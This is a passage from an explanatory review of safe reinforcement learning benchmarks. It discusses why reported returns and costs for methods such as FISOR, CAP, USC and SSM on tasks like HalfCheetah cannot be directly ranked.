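The conservative critic was safe on this task, while the reachability method, FISOR, had a cost nearly 15 times the limit. One task is too little to judge either approach, and the scoring puts FISOR at a disadvantage. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), which also presents a method based on state-by-state safety, explains that DSRL judges every method by its average cost. A method that aims for no violations may give up reward, and the benchmark gives it no credit for a cost below the limit. This doesn't explain FISOR's score of 14.93, though, because a policy without violations would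 have an average cost of zero.

### Why separate results cannot be ranked

Papers can define different costs and limits for tasks with the same name. In CAP's version of HalfCheetah, the cost is the robot's speed and the limit is 152. The tests of USC used a limit of 0.1, so a cost of 20 would be well below CAP's limit but far above the one used for USC. RESPO's original experiments penalised running backwards, and the two 2026 comparisons counted steps above a speed threshold, with a budget of 25.

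Even results on the same task with the same budget may not be comparable. On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC had a return of 2,868 and SSM had 2,754, both at zero cost. But OQ-SAC's figure comes from three runs of 500,000 steps and SSM's from five runs of a million, with different code and test procedures. Those differences could easily explain the 4% gap.

The definition of safety matters most, because a policy can meet a limit on average cost and still have some episodes with very high costs. An agent built to keep the cost of every episode within a limit, one of the constraints that Wachi and colleagues list, would probably give up some return to avoid such episodes. It would then look worse in a table of returns and average costs than a policy it was designed to improve on.

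Rare accidents hardly appear in these tables, because a crash that happens in one episode in 1,000 will usually not occur in a test of 100 episodes.

The benchmarks also don't compare the alternatives with constrained planning in a learned model, which is the comparison that matters most for choosing one. The expected-cost methods in the online benchmarks are all model-free, so methods such as CAP and SafeDreamer are missing. Conservative critics appear in the offline benchmark, and CSC was a baseline for DRPO and USC, but neither of the broad 2026 online comparisons includes CSC.

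Exact reachability is missing because it can't be computed on a grid in Safety-Gymnasium, which, as Oh and colleagues point out, gives the agent more than 40 observations and no equations of motion. A grid calculation would be possible on a task with three or four state variables, but results on such a task would show little about how well the learned methods handle cameras and crowded rooms.
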